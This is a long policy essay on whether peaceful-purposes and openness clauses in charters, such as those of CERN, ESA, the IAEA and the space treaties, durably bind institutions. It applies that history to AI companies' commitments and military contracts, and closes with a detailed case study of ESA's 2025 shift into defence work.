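# Can founding charters durably bind AI institutions to peaceful and open work?

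## What peaceful-purposes and openness clauses say, and how they can change

A peaceful-purposes clause is a provision in a founding document or treaty that limits an organisation's work, or activity in a particular place, to peaceful ends. Governments wrote most of the well-known ones between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, for nuclear physics, atomic energy, Antarctica and outer space. Much of the technology in these fields is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a rocket that lifts a weather satellite can also lift a warhead. Several of the same founding documents and treaties also contain an openness clause, which requires an organisation or its members to publish or share results.

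Both are purpose clauses, provisions in a founding document that set out what an organisation exists to do and what it may not do. The document may be a treaty, a statute, a certificate of incorporation or a published mission statement. "Charter" covers them all, though their legal force differs a good deal. Interest in these old clauses has revived with artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI companies have written a public purpose into their charters and proposals for an international AI body often use one of the older organisations as a model.

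### Six texts compared

The oldest of the six main texts is CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which established the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material, works under a 1956 statute, which it publishes. Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) in 1959, and it applies to the area south of 60 degrees south latitude. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic treaty of space law. *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (Gantt, 2003) reprints its main provisions.

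The other two belong to organisations that operate in orbit. The European Space Agency (ESA) pools the space programmes of its member states under the *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (UK Treaty Series, 1981). Governments created Inmarsat under the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1979) to give ships satellite communications.

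| Charter | Words on peaceful use | Names military work? | Openness duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Convention, Article II | "no concern with work for military requirements" | Yes | Results "published or otherwise made generally available" |
| IAEA Statute, Articles II and VIII | Agency assistance must not "further any military purpose" | Yes, but only for the Agency's own assistance | Exchange of information through the Agency |
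| Antarctic Treaty, Articles I and III | "peaceful purposes only" | Yes: "any measures of a military nature" | Results "exchanged and made freely available", as far as feasible |
| Outer Space Treaty, Articles IV and XI | Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" | In part: bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres | Information to the public, as far as feasible |
| ESA Convention, Articles II and III | "exclusively peaceful purposes" | No | Scientific results, after the experimenters have had first use |
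| Inmarsat Convention, Article 3 | "exclusively for peaceful purposes" | No | No general duty to publish |

Similarly worded clauses can differ widely in scope. CERN's applies to everything the organisation does. The IAEA's applies only to help that the Agency gives or supervises, so a member that builds weapons with its own materials and staff does not breach Article II. The Antarctic Treaty regulates a place rather than an organisation. It allows soldiers and military equipment there for scientific research, as the Outer Space Treaty does on the Moon, so both treaties restrict what people do, regardless of who employs them.

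The Antarctic Treaty bans military measures in general and gives bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples ("such as"). The Outer Space Treaty has a similar list but no general ban in front of it, which leaves room to argue about anything the list omits.

Openness duties vary just as much. CERN must release all its experimental and theoretical results. ESA must publish its scientific results, but it shares inventions and technical data with its member states, so a launcher design need never become public. Both conventions let a member state withhold its own information on security grounds. A laboratory with a strong duty to publish cannot easily take on classified work, which makes military contracts harder to accept, but armies can still read the results it publishes.

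### Two readings of "peaceful"

Lawyers disagree about what the word "peaceful" excludes when a charter adds nothing more specific. Some read it as "non-military", which rules out all military work, including defensive work. Others read it as "non-aggressive", which rules out only aggression and so allows spy satellites and army radio links.

The United States promoted both readings within about five years, according to *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023), a legal history of the phrase in space law. In January 1957, nine months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American diplomats at the United Nations proposed international inspection of space objects as a step toward a future "devoted exclusively to peaceful and scientific purposes". A year later President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier that both countries were testing military missiles in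 outer space and that the time had come to stop. In these talks the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and the Soviet Union all used "peaceful" to mean non-military. By 1964 ten delegations had asked for a binding rule limiting all of outer space to non-military use. One of them spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which added the support of 47 countries.

The United States flew its first successful Corona spy satellite in 1960, and a ban on military uses of space would have ended the programme. In December 1962 the American representative at the UN, Albert Gore Sr., defined peaceful as "non-aggressive and beneficial". He argued that space activities should be judged by whether they complied with the UN Charter, because no workable line divided military from non-military uses. An American statement in 1965 repeated the definition without "beneficial".

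The legal basis for this reading is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves each state's right to defend itself against armed attack. Gantt, a Washington lawyer, reasons that a right of self-defence implies a right to prepare for it, with standing forces and with defensive objects in space. Gore also makes a strong practical point that the same navigation signal guides fishing boats and warships, and nothing in the signal distinguishes one use from the other.

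The main objection to reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" is that a peaceful-purposes clause would then add nothing to its signatories' existing duties. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already forbids states to threaten or use force, in space as elsewhere. Persoz describes the result as a norm that lost its substance while nobody questioned its validity. The non-aggressive reading spread anyway. Hungary called it "improper" in 1966, but France adopted it in 1980, and it underlies the draft treaty on space weapons that China and Russia proposed in 2008.

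### Why the rule covers the Moon and leaves out Earth orbit

The first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, whether in orbit, on a celestial body or stationed in space in some other way. The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. Neither paragraph requires peaceful use of Earth orbit. Gantt concludes that the article allows states to orbit reconnaissance satellites and even defensive lasers.

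The split suited the two governments that wrote the drafts. The United States already depended on satellites for intelligence and early warning, and a peaceful-use rule for orbit would have restricted them, at least on the strict reading. Neither government had anything to give up on the Moon. The Soviet probe Luna 9 had just landed there, nobody knew what materials the surface held, and neither side could be sure of landing people first, so a ban protected each against the other's success. India, Japan, Argentina and several other delegations asked for the rule to cover all of space. The Soviet Union dismissed Argentina's proposal, and India's failed too.

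That refusal is the best evidence of what "peaceful" meant in 1967. Article III of the treaty already applied the UN Charter, including its ban on the use of force, to all of space. If "peaceful" had meant only "non-aggressive", extending it to orbit would have changed nothing, and the superpowers would have had no reason to resist. Persoz makes this argument, and it is hard to rebut. The superpowers may only have wanted to avoid a quarrel over the word, but that explanation also depends on many states reading it strictly. The argument is weaker for later charters. When governments founded ESA in 1975 and chose the same word, the American definition had been on record for over a decade.

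Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty places no general duty of peaceful use on an organisation that operates satellites, so any such duty has to come from the organisation's own charter. The charter's wording may still depend on general law for its meaning. In a paper for a UN committee, the legal department of the European Space Agency (2018) explained that it interprets "exclusively peaceful purposes" with regard to the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and customary law. The meaning of such a clause can therefore change when the law changes, without any decision by the organisation.

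### Four ways a clause loses force

The most visible way to change a clause is amendment, in which the members rewrite or delete it. Most of these charters make that difficult. Anything that makes a clause harder to change than an ordinary decision is a form of entrenchment, and the strongest form in these texts is a requirement of unanimity. CERN's members revised much of their treaty with effect from 1971, but the current sentence on military work is identical to the one in the original *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Treaty Series, 1960).

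Amendment can be slow even with a lower threshold. Inmarsat's amendments needed ratification by two-thirds of its member states, and the ratifying states' designated operators had to hold two-thirds of the investment. Auckenthaler, then its general counsel, reported in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (1995) that one set of amendments had taken four years to ratify and that another was still unratified after six.

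| Charter | Who must accept an amendment | Route to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| CERN Convention | Every member state | International Court of Justice, unless the states in dispute choose another route |
| ESA Convention | Every member state | Arbitration, at the request of any party to the dispute |
| Antarctic Treaty | Every state with a vote at the treaty's meetings | International Court of Justice, only if all parties to the dispute consent |
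| IAEA Statute | Two-thirds of votes cast, then two-thirds of all members | International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another route |
| Inmarsat Convention | Two-thirds of member states, with two-thirds of investment | Court or arbitration, only by consent |

Requiring unanimity for amendments protects a clause against repeal, but it can also prevent members from making a vague clause precise, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. A single member that benefits from the vagueness can block the change.

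When amendment takes years, members have a reason to reinterpret a clause instead of rewriting it. Inmarsat once took "peaceful purposes" to bar ships in armed conflict from using its satellites, except for distress calls and other humanitarian messages. Auckenthaler reported that by 1995 the organisation allowed forces acting under the UN Security Council to use them, even while fighting. The peaceful-purposes sentence in Article 3 still had its original wording, although amendments had extended Inmarsat's services from ships to aircraft. IMSO (2024), the successor body that oversees satellite safety services for ships, still has a duty to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes".

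International law provides a basis for reinterpreting treaties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3)(b) also requires them to consider subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do after signing, to the extent that it establishes their agreement about what the treaty means. The conduct of one powerful state does not meet that condition, and neither does the conduct of several if the rest disagree.

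Silence is hard to interpret. When France signed the Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty with its own peaceful-purposes article, it declared that the article merely restated the UN Charter's ban on force. The declaration drew no reaction. Persoz advises caution about counting that as agreement, because governments do not routinely answer each other's declarations and many lacked the interest, knowledge or staff to follow the subject. She would also give less weight to what states do wherever security is at stake. A state that arms out of fear frightens others into doing the same, so their similar behavior may reflect an arms race rather than growing agreement about a text.

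Auckenthaler comes close to the opposite view. He compares an organisation's founding treaty to a constitution, which has to evolve. Inmarsat had grown from 28 member states in 1979 to 75 in 1994, and he saw no reason why the founders' intentions should override the political will of the current membership. He was defending a commercial venture, not a military one, but his reasoning extends to any clause. This is awkward for a purpose clause, because the future members it was meant to restrain would decide what it means.

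A workaround moves the work somewhere the clause does not reach, without changing the clause's words or their meaning. In 1994, for example, Inmarsat's council decided to develop a satellite system for hand-held phones through a separate company under English law, in which Inmarsat would buy no more than 15 per cent of the ordinary shares. The motives were financial, because the system would cost nearly $3 billion and the investors in Inmarsat itself had unlimited liability. Nothing in Auckenthaler's account suggests that Inmarsat was trying to escape the peaceful-purposes clause. Still, a clause about how "the Organization" shall act does not by its own terms bind a company in which the Organization holds a minority of the shares.

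Non-enforcement is the least visible of the four. The clause stays in place, but when somebody breaches it, nobody with the power to object does so. Under the Antarctic and Inmarsat texts, no state can take another to court or arbitration without the other's consent. CERN, ESA and the IAEA have formally stronger rules, but only governments and, at ESA, the agency itself can use them. The governments with a right to complain are largely the ones that sat on the council, approved the activity and paid for it, and their conduct then counts as evidence of what the clause means. Outsiders have little chance of enforcing the clause themselves. The ESA Convention gives the agency immunity from national courts in most matters, and the IAEA can ask the International Court for an advisory opinion only if the UN General Assembly authorises the request.

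### Where an AI company can put a promise

Company law and contract law take the place of treaty law when a company promises to keep its work peaceful or open, and the strength of the promise depends heavily on which document contains it. In Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, the usual order runs from hardest to easiest to change:

1. The certificate of incorporation, which creates the company. The board must propose a change, holders of a majority of the voting shares must normally approve it, and the company must file it with the state. Founders can raise the bar, for instance by giving one class of shares a veto. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a named public benefit against profit, names that benefit here.
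2. The bylaws, which are the internal rules on directors, officers and meetings. Shareholders can change them, and the certificate commonly lets the board do so alone. A bylaw that contradicts the certificate has no effect.
3. A customer contract. Neither side can ordinarily rewrite it alone and a court can enforce it, but two signatures are enough to change it in private, and most contracts expire.
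4. The usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with the company's AI models. Management can revise it when it likes, subject to any notice it has promised to existing customers.
5. The mission statement. Unless the same words appear in the certificate, management can replace them in an afternoon.

The contract's place in this order depends on who wants the change. If a defence ministry presses for wider use and the company resists, a signed limit can hold until the contract's term ends, which makes it more durable than a bylaw that the board could drop at its next meeting. If both sides want to remove the limit, they can agree to remove it. A lawful-use term, which lets a government customer use an AI system for any lawful purpose, will usually prevail over a stricter usage policy, the layer below the contract.

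None of the five starts with anything close to CERN's requirement that amendments be unanimous. If the board and a controlling shareholder agree, they can amend even the certificate, unless the founders gave someone else a veto. More specific commitments also tend to be easier to change. Certificates usually state a broad purpose, such as benefit to humanity, while limits on weapons or surveillance tend to be in usage policies, which management can change by itself.

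## Three views on whether a charter can bind

People with enough votes can rewrite any of these documents, and people without them can often reinterpret the text instead. Some writers think a purpose clause is still worth writing, because a clear founding commitment can shape an institution for decades. Others hold that a charter does, and should, mean what its members need it to mean. A more sceptical group trusts a clause only where someone outside the institution can check or block what the institution does.

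### The case for a clear commitment

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposes to write a civilian purpose into AI development before the most powerful systems exist. In his "CERN for AI", countries and companies would pool their resources in one project "for civilian rather than military purposes", which would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. He argues that everyone on Earth bears the risks of AI that outperforms people, so neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its own interests should build it alone. A project with a long lead could also slow down for safety without worrying about competitors.

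The project's civilian purpose matters because rival governments would have to agree to let it get ahead of them. One incentive Brundage offers is a smaller threat from each other's military AI, which would let them spend less on their own. A government that expected the project to arm its rivals would have little reason to agree. Brundage cites CERN as proof that countries can develop a technology in one place while sharing decisions about it. He also wants strong whistleblowing procedures and a way to remove leaders, because he does not expect the charter's wording to enforce itself.

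Military use is among the things he is "most unsure about". He considers letting the project do defensive military work after all, and perhaps spreading the results around the world so that no country gains an offensive advantage. Founders who wrote the clause that way would adopt the non-aggressive reading before the organisation opened.

Persoz objects that the non-aggressive reading empties the principle of meaning, and she gives a historical account of how this could happen without an open dispute. The United States never asked other governments to abandon the principle. It kept praising peaceful use in public and put its narrower definition on record only in specialised UN committees. An open challenge might have started an argument in which other governments reaffirmed the strict meaning.

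Persoz doubts the erosion will stop there. Once "peaceful" means no more than the UN Charter requires, governments can start narrowing the Charter's own terms. American diplomats have already called "use of force" unclear when applied to space. In 2019 France announced plans for satellites with lasers, which its defence minister said could act against "those who come too close". Persoz points out that the right of self-defence normally requires an armed attack, and a close approach by another satellite does not automatically count as one.

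People who favour clear commitments conclude that governments chose this erosion and could have avoided it. ESA's history gives them some support. Johann-Dietrich Wörner, a former head of the agency, said that he would normally accept defence as peaceful. But the member states had a "rather radical interpretation" of the phrase, the Jersey Evening Post reported, so ESA worked on no military projects at all. The convention's wording has not changed since, so the strict reading was clearly available. But that reading lasted only as long as the members wanted it, as the opposing camp would predict.

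Persoz's own explanation makes the erosion look less like a free choice. She describes a spiral in which one government loosens its reading out of fear and others copy it to avoid a disadvantage. The first government has a real choice, but each one after it has less. She would discount practice driven by fear, and she also wants international courts and scholars to challenge it, though courts can do so only where they have jurisdiction.

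### The case for letting members decide

ESA now says that its clause "prohibits aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace" but allows it to develop defence technology for its members. It told Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, that this reading has been consistent over time, which is hard to reconcile with what Wörner said. His successor, Josef Aschbacher, told Posaner (2025), in *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, that the convention needs no amendment. He said the best proof that governments accept the reading is that they asked him to propose a defence programme.

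This is circular as proof, since the clause was supposed to restrain these same governments. The democratic argument behind it is better. Member states wrote the convention, pay for the agency, and answer to voters who may want protection more than fidelity to a text from 1975. Finabel (2024), a body that works on cooperation between European armies, quotes the former Belgian defence minister Jean-Pol Poncelet, who similarly said that the founders chose their words for the Cold War and that the concept has since evolved.

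Another argument rests on the ordinary meaning of "peaceful". In a speech in Brussels, the head of ESA said that its planned satellites would help Europe to "dissuade and mitigate acts of aggression". If a reconnaissance satellite makes an attack less likely, calling it peaceful is not obviously a misuse of the word.

Kazuto Suzuki, a Japanese scholar of space policy, took this further. Japan's parliament resolved in 1969 to use space for "exclusively peaceful purposes", meaning to keep the armed forces out of space programmes altogether. Suzuki (2007), in *Space*, argued that the rule did Japan little harm while American satellites met its needs, but far more once Japanese troops were serving abroad and North Korea had fired a missile over the country, when it left "no room for maneuver".

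Suzuki describes some perverse effects of Japan's strict rule. Japanese soldiers on UN peacekeeping missions could not use Japan's satellites. The defence agency was the main user of the country's reconnaissance satellites but could take no part in the programme, while the office nominally in charge had too few staff to oversee it. Suzuki wanted Japan to adopt the non-aggressive reading and keep its pacifist constitution as a limit. He also suggested sharing satellite images so that Asian governments could watch each other's troop movements. Supporters of a strict rule need to address the fact that it can forbid activities that make war less likely.

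Google's leaders made a related case in February 2025, when the company dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They replaced the fixed prohibitions with a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, within widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

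Hassabis gave further reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said many organisations now had capable language models. On that argument, a refusal by Google would withhold much less than it once did. He also thought that democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely capable, for instance with defences against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

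Hassabis's deeper objection is to fixed rules themselves. In Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind, he says that people who write firm principles years in advance will probably "draw the lines in the wrong places". He also thinks a governance board would probably fail in a crisis. He came to prefer earning trust inside Google, so that he would have a say when a safety question came up.

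Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes those remarks and rejects them. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the laboratory, resigned over its contract with the Pentagon. He sees a principle as something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, which a promise to weigh benefits against harms does not prevent. He accepts that a board might fail under pressure, but an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Turner is more convincing on what a commitment is for, but Hassabis's worry that founders will draw the line in the wrong place remains.

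The argument from members' needs also works better for ESA than for Google, because twenty-three governments support ESA's reading, whereas Google's executives changed the principles and the people the old pledge protected had no vote.

### The case for outside checks

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, tentatively suggests that a group of democracies led by the United States should build AGI together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The draft treaty promises to benefit all humanity, but Forethought distrusts the United States, as the strongest member, and does not rely on that promise to stop it from seizing the project.

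Forethought's proposal relies on hardware and encryption. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A government that reinterpreted the treaty in its own favour would still need the other founders' cooperation. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", however, and a kill switch is better suited to stopping a takeover than a gradual drift into military work.

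In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. Under the contract, the system "should not" be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Turner calling this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation.

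A stronger verb would solve only part of the problem, because Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated servers, where Google could not see a breach. Before the deal, he drafted a 25-page alternative that required human control over each use of force and let a neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, verify compliance. A customer that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show the company its legal reasoning. A review board of senior staff would advise on contracts, and an annual report to the company's AI employees would list each time management overruled the board. Turner says the board would add friction but could not prevent a bad deal. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) suggests that contracts will stay open to loopholes unless Congress legislates.

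Anthropic is an awkward case for this camp because it refused the Pentagon's lawful-use term and kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, although no inspector or court forced it to. Turner replies that society cannot count on having people in charge who would do this. A harder problem is that an outside check depends on somebody accepting it, and the governments that most need checking are often powerful enough to refuse.

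### What evidence would count

A clause that nobody wanted to break tells us little. The useful cases are those in which someone had a strong reason to break a clause and enough power to try. Even then, the claim that charters follow their members' needs is hard to refute, because almost any outcome can look like what the members needed. The best evidence against it would be a clause that stopped members from doing something most of them wanted. The disagreement comes down to seven questions:

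- Who interprets the clause? If ESA's members turned down defence work they wanted because of the text, that favours clear commitments. If they changed the reading openly and together, it supports leaving meaning to members. A change that went through only because nobody outside could object would strengthen the case for outside checks.
- Do strict definitions last? Japan's space programme and German research both tested explicit limits on military work. Survival through a serious threat would be strong evidence for precise wording, and repeal at the first threat would be evidence against it. Much depends on the standard, since Japan's rule held for almost forty years, which is a success for anyone who hoped for decades and a failure for anyone who hoped for permanence.
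- Can anyone control use on a shared system? Satellite networks and the space station serve many users at once, as AI models do. A clause gains credibility if an operator turned military users away because of it. If operators could not tell users apart, or did not try, then limits on use need technical controls as well as words.
- Does the subject matter explain success? CERN may have stayed civilian because its charter says so, or because armies had little use for particle physics. Records of military proposals that CERN rejected under its charter would support the first explanation. An absence of such proposals would make CERN a poor guide to AI, which armies plainly want.
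- Does inspection help? Antarctica and nuclear energy have inspection rights, which let outsiders or other members visit and check. Advocates of outside checks need cases in which inspectors found a breach and somebody then acted on it. Long compliance with few inspections would suggest that the parties' interests, or their commitment, did most of the work.
- Can company law enforce a purpose? The clearest evidence would be a court or regulator that made an AI company keep to its founding purpose against the wishes of its board and investors. If only insiders can sue, the purpose is likely to follow whoever controls the company.
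- Can a company refuse its government? A company that kept its limits and survived the retaliation would show that a commitment can hold without an outside enforcer. But if the government simply bought the same capability from a competitor, Hassabis's point about widely available models would gain force, and the case for binding every supplier by law would too.

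## Who decides what "peaceful" means? The European Space Agency

In November 2025 the member states of the European Space Agency agreed to fund a programme with openly military uses. The clause limiting the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes" still had the wording that ten governments signed in Paris in May 1975. Only its interpretation had changed, so the case shows fairly clearly who controls a purpose clause when its text stays the same.

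### Civilian programmes, military customers

The phrase appears three times in the main text of ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), twice in the preamble and once in Article II, without a definition. Under an annex, each member is asked to offer the others a share in any new "civil space project" it plans, which suggests that the drafters expected members to have military projects too and left those out of the scheme. A strict reader can take this as a sign that the drafters pictured a civilian agency, but it also shows that they could have used "civil" in Article II and chose a vaguer word.

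For decades ESA "assiduously disavowed any connection to military space activities", according to Breaking Defense's *In historic shift, ESA poised to take on defense role*. Armed forces still used what it built. *Space and security policy in Europe* (Silvestri, 2003) records that the Helios 1 reconnaissance satellites were tested at ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands and flew on Ariane, the rocket ESA had developed. In 1993 ESA's committee on international relations recommended keeping an open mind about helping the Western European Union, a defence alliance, set up satellite surveillance.

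Article IX of the convention weakens the later claim by ESA officials that Helios proved members had accepted military work. It requires ESA to let any member use its facilities for that member's own programmes, at the member's expense, as long as ESA's own work does not suffer. The next paragraph lets the agency assist with members' projects only if they fall "within the purpose of the Agency", but the rule on facilities has no such condition. ESA could therefore test a French spy satellite and still hold that its own purpose was strictly civilian. The launches are little better as evidence, since a commercial company, Arianespace, sold them.

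### Two officials, two readings

The pressure to go further came from the European Union, a separate organisation with different members. In November 2001 Romano Prodi, president of the European Commission, asked a meeting of ESA's ministers in Edinburgh to pay more attention to security and, indirectly, to defence. Two months later the European Parliament resolved that the EU's space activities should be for peaceful purposes only, but conceded that these could include military applications for peacekeeping, as CORDIS's *MEPs call for peaceful application of EU space strategy* (2002) reported.

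ESA answered Prodi in a June 2002 website article, which SpaceNews reposted. The director general, Antonio Rodotà, said that the agency should contribute to European security but that this would not "consist in starting up military programmes, let there be no mistake". The writer added that ESA's convention "rules out any military activity".

A few paragraphs later, Jean-Pol Poncelet, ESA's director of strategy and a former Belgian defence minister, read the same clause differently. He said it now "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'". Asked whether ESA should amend the convention, he replied "Certainly not". He wanted everyone to interpret it in the same way, and he thought they already did, because no member state had considered the Ariane launches of military satellites a breach of ESA's principles. He took this as a sign that the consensus had "evolved naturally".

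Poncelet was treating silence about somebody else's satellite as agreement. There was also a commercial motive. Commercial satellites made up only about 30 per cent of the world market, so security customers offered European industry much new business. The article's example of security work was Norway, which used satellites to watch its fishing grounds, merchant ships and oil interests. The writer said this had nothing to do with strictly military matters, so it would have been acceptable under Rodotà's reading too.

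### A legal review, then two decades of caution

ESA adopted Poncelet's reading within about eighteen months. In December 2003 a group of research institutes published the ESA-funded study for which Silvestri was rapporteur. They found that the words "exclusively peaceful purposes" had traditionally hindered explicitly security-related work at the agency. They also reported that ESA had recently and officially re-evaluated the legal meaning of its convention, and had concluded that nothing in the text stopped it from running programmes for defence or for the national and international bodies in charge of defence. ESA had also set up a system of security clearances.

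The researchers welcomed this mainly for financial reasons. Europe's military space spending was about a thirtieth of America's, and they thought that using one agency for civilian and military work would keep Europe from paying for the same technology twice. They suggested a security and defence authority inside ESA. They also noted that the convention's optional programmes, which members can join or decline, would make it easier for defence ministries to take part.

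But no defence programme followed for over twenty years. The evidence that Silvestri and his colleagues gathered suggests one likely cause: governments wanted to keep their military satellites under national control. France spent more than twice as much on military space as all the other European countries together, and it had little reason to put that work under joint control. The clause probably contributed too, since the researchers found that it had hindered security work and ESA thought it worth a legal review. It is hard to tell how much the clause mattered, because few governments were asking ESA for a defence programme in those years.

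Meanwhile the agency moved into security through two programmes shared with the EU. One is Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. A caption in ESA's 2002 article described it as "a complete civil system", while Silvestri's group saw "an obvious military dimension". By March 2026 the Aerospace Corporation (2026) listed it as dual-use. The other, GMES, began as an environmental monitoring scheme. Its sponsors then extended it to foreign and security policy and named it Global Monitoring for Environment and Security to reflect this. It is now called Copernicus.

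The EU's influence grew with its contributions, which made up 23.4 per cent of ESA's €7.8 billion budget in 2024. Sacchi (2024), writing for Finabel, thinks the EU may have helped to push the agency toward security. She describes ESA's position by then as "defence for space" rather than "space for defence". The agency would protect satellites against jamming and cyberattack but would not build them to support military operations. It worked with the European Defence Agency, an EU body, on the cyber risks to space systems that armed forces use.

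For a while, that line let ESA take on security work without giving up its civilian character. But each step also set a precedent for the next. In a speech published by ESA, Josef Aschbacher, the current director general, told a Brussels conference in October 2025 that "no new legal or international agreements are required" for a defence programme. He named Galileo and Copernicus among the security systems ESA had already helped develop.

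### The 2025 mandate

By then, Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American support had raised defence budgets across Europe. In June 2025 Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defence and space, asked ESA's council for "Space for Defence and Defence of Space", according to the European Commission's text, including satellites that could photograph a given spot every thirty minutes in any weather. At the same meeting the council passed an enabling resolution for a new optional programme, European Resilience from Space, which ESA (2025) described as serving "resilience and security purposes".

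The programme would combine national and European satellites for surveillance, navigation and secure communications. By October Aschbacher was promising images of the same place less than thirty minutes apart, close to what Kubilius had requested. Aschbacher stressed that each country would keep control of its own satellites and that ESA would not replace national military systems. A European official told Breaking Defense that ESA would help design and develop the planned observation satellites, but the EU would own the system.

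Aschbacher told Posaner that the member states had discussed the wording "at length" in 2024 and that "peaceful purposes" was now "really interpreted for defence". Ministers confirmed this in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, in a resolution stating that ESA's intergovernmental framework gave it "the credentials and tools" to develop space systems "for security and defence". ESA called this a "historic change" on its press slides. ESA itself now used Poncelet's adjective from 2002, describing a mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" in a written statement reported in Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025).

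News reports disagree about how much money ESA sought and how much it secured. Three weeks before the vote, the plan was for €1 billion, according to Gatti (2025) in *ESA advances ERS program, marking shift toward dual-use and defense*. Breaking Defense then reported that ministers had approved €1.35 billion. Payload's *ESA Keeps the Door Open for More Defense Funding* reports that ESA sought €1.35 billion and secured €1.2 billion. United24 Media's *Europe Enters New Era of Space Militarization* gives dollar figures in the same proportion as Payload's two sums.

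The lower figure, €1.2 billion, is the better estimate of what governments pledged. ESA members accept a programme and subscribe to it in separate steps, so ministers could approve a €1.35 billion plan and leave part of it unfunded. The agency also kept subscriptions open for another year, which it does not normally do, and said it would ask defence ministries for at least €250 million more. That is more than the gap between the two figures, so ESA was hoping to expand the programme as well as fund the rest of the plan. The €1.2 billion is about 5 per cent of the €22.1 billion that members committed for three years.

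In January 2026 ESA made the work part of its permanent structure by appointing Laurent Jaffart to head a new directorate for resilience, navigation and connectivity, which will follow the "security and defence priorities" of the member states and the EU. By March, Parsonson could show in *What does "exclusively peaceful" really mean?* that members were more enthusiastic about the programme than about exploration. They had pledged €166.63 million to its Earth observation element, two-thirds more than the €100 million requested. Human and robotic exploration, which has almost no military use, had received about €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA had projected.

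Later in 2026, officials agreed on what the future observation satellites must be able to do. This agreement was expected to attract further subscriptions, according to Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash*. ESA's ministers next meet in Rome on 15 December 2026 (ESA, 2026).

### Was the reading consistent?

ESA's statement that it has "consistently" read the clause as forbidding only aggression does not match the record from 2002 and 2003. Rodotà ruled out military programmes, ESA said on its website that the convention excluded military activity, and a year later the agency re-evaluated the clause's meaning. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson consulted, thinks the current reading is sound, but she also says that ESA stayed out of defence in its early years. She traces the broader reading back "at least 20 years", which is roughly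 when the legal review took place.

A more charitable reading of the claim is that the law always allowed defence work and the members chose not to do any. The "historic change" of 2025 would then be a change of policy, which would remove the contradiction. ESA's lawyers have held the same legal position for some time. Ferrazzani's *The European Space Agency as a European Institution* (2016) tied the clause to general international law two years before the agency's legal department did so at the UN.

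It does not fit the 2002 article, though, where the writer based the refusal on the convention, not on policy. That sentence might be a press officer's gloss, since Rodotà's quoted words cover only starting military programmes. Poncelet's statement that the phrase "no longer has the meaning intended at the time by the founders" is harder to explain away. He was arguing for the reading that ESA now holds, and he admitted that it was new.

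### How a majority can start what only unanimity could authorise

ESA's convention is hard to amend but easy to build on. Science and other basic activities are mandatory, and every member pays for them. Most of what ESA builds, including rockets and navigation satellites, falls under optional programmes instead. The two kinds of decision need very different majorities:

| Decision | What the convention requires | States needed, out of 23 |
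|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Article II | Acceptance by every member state | 23 |
| Set the level of funding for science and basic activities | A unanimous vote | 23 |
| Accept an optional programme | A majority of all member states | 12 |
| Stay out of an optional programme | A formal declaration within three months | 1 |
| Take a dispute about Article II to arbitration | A request by one party, if the council has not settled it | 1 |

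When somebody proposes a defence programme, the council's chairman sends the proposal to every member. The council then votes, and if it accepts the programme, it also accepts, at least implicitly, that the work is peaceful. Members then have three months to opt out by declaring that they are not interested. The rest agree on a budget and pay for it, normally in proportion to national income. A country that opted out cannot vote on matters that concern only the programme, so it has no say if the participants later add a more aggressive use.

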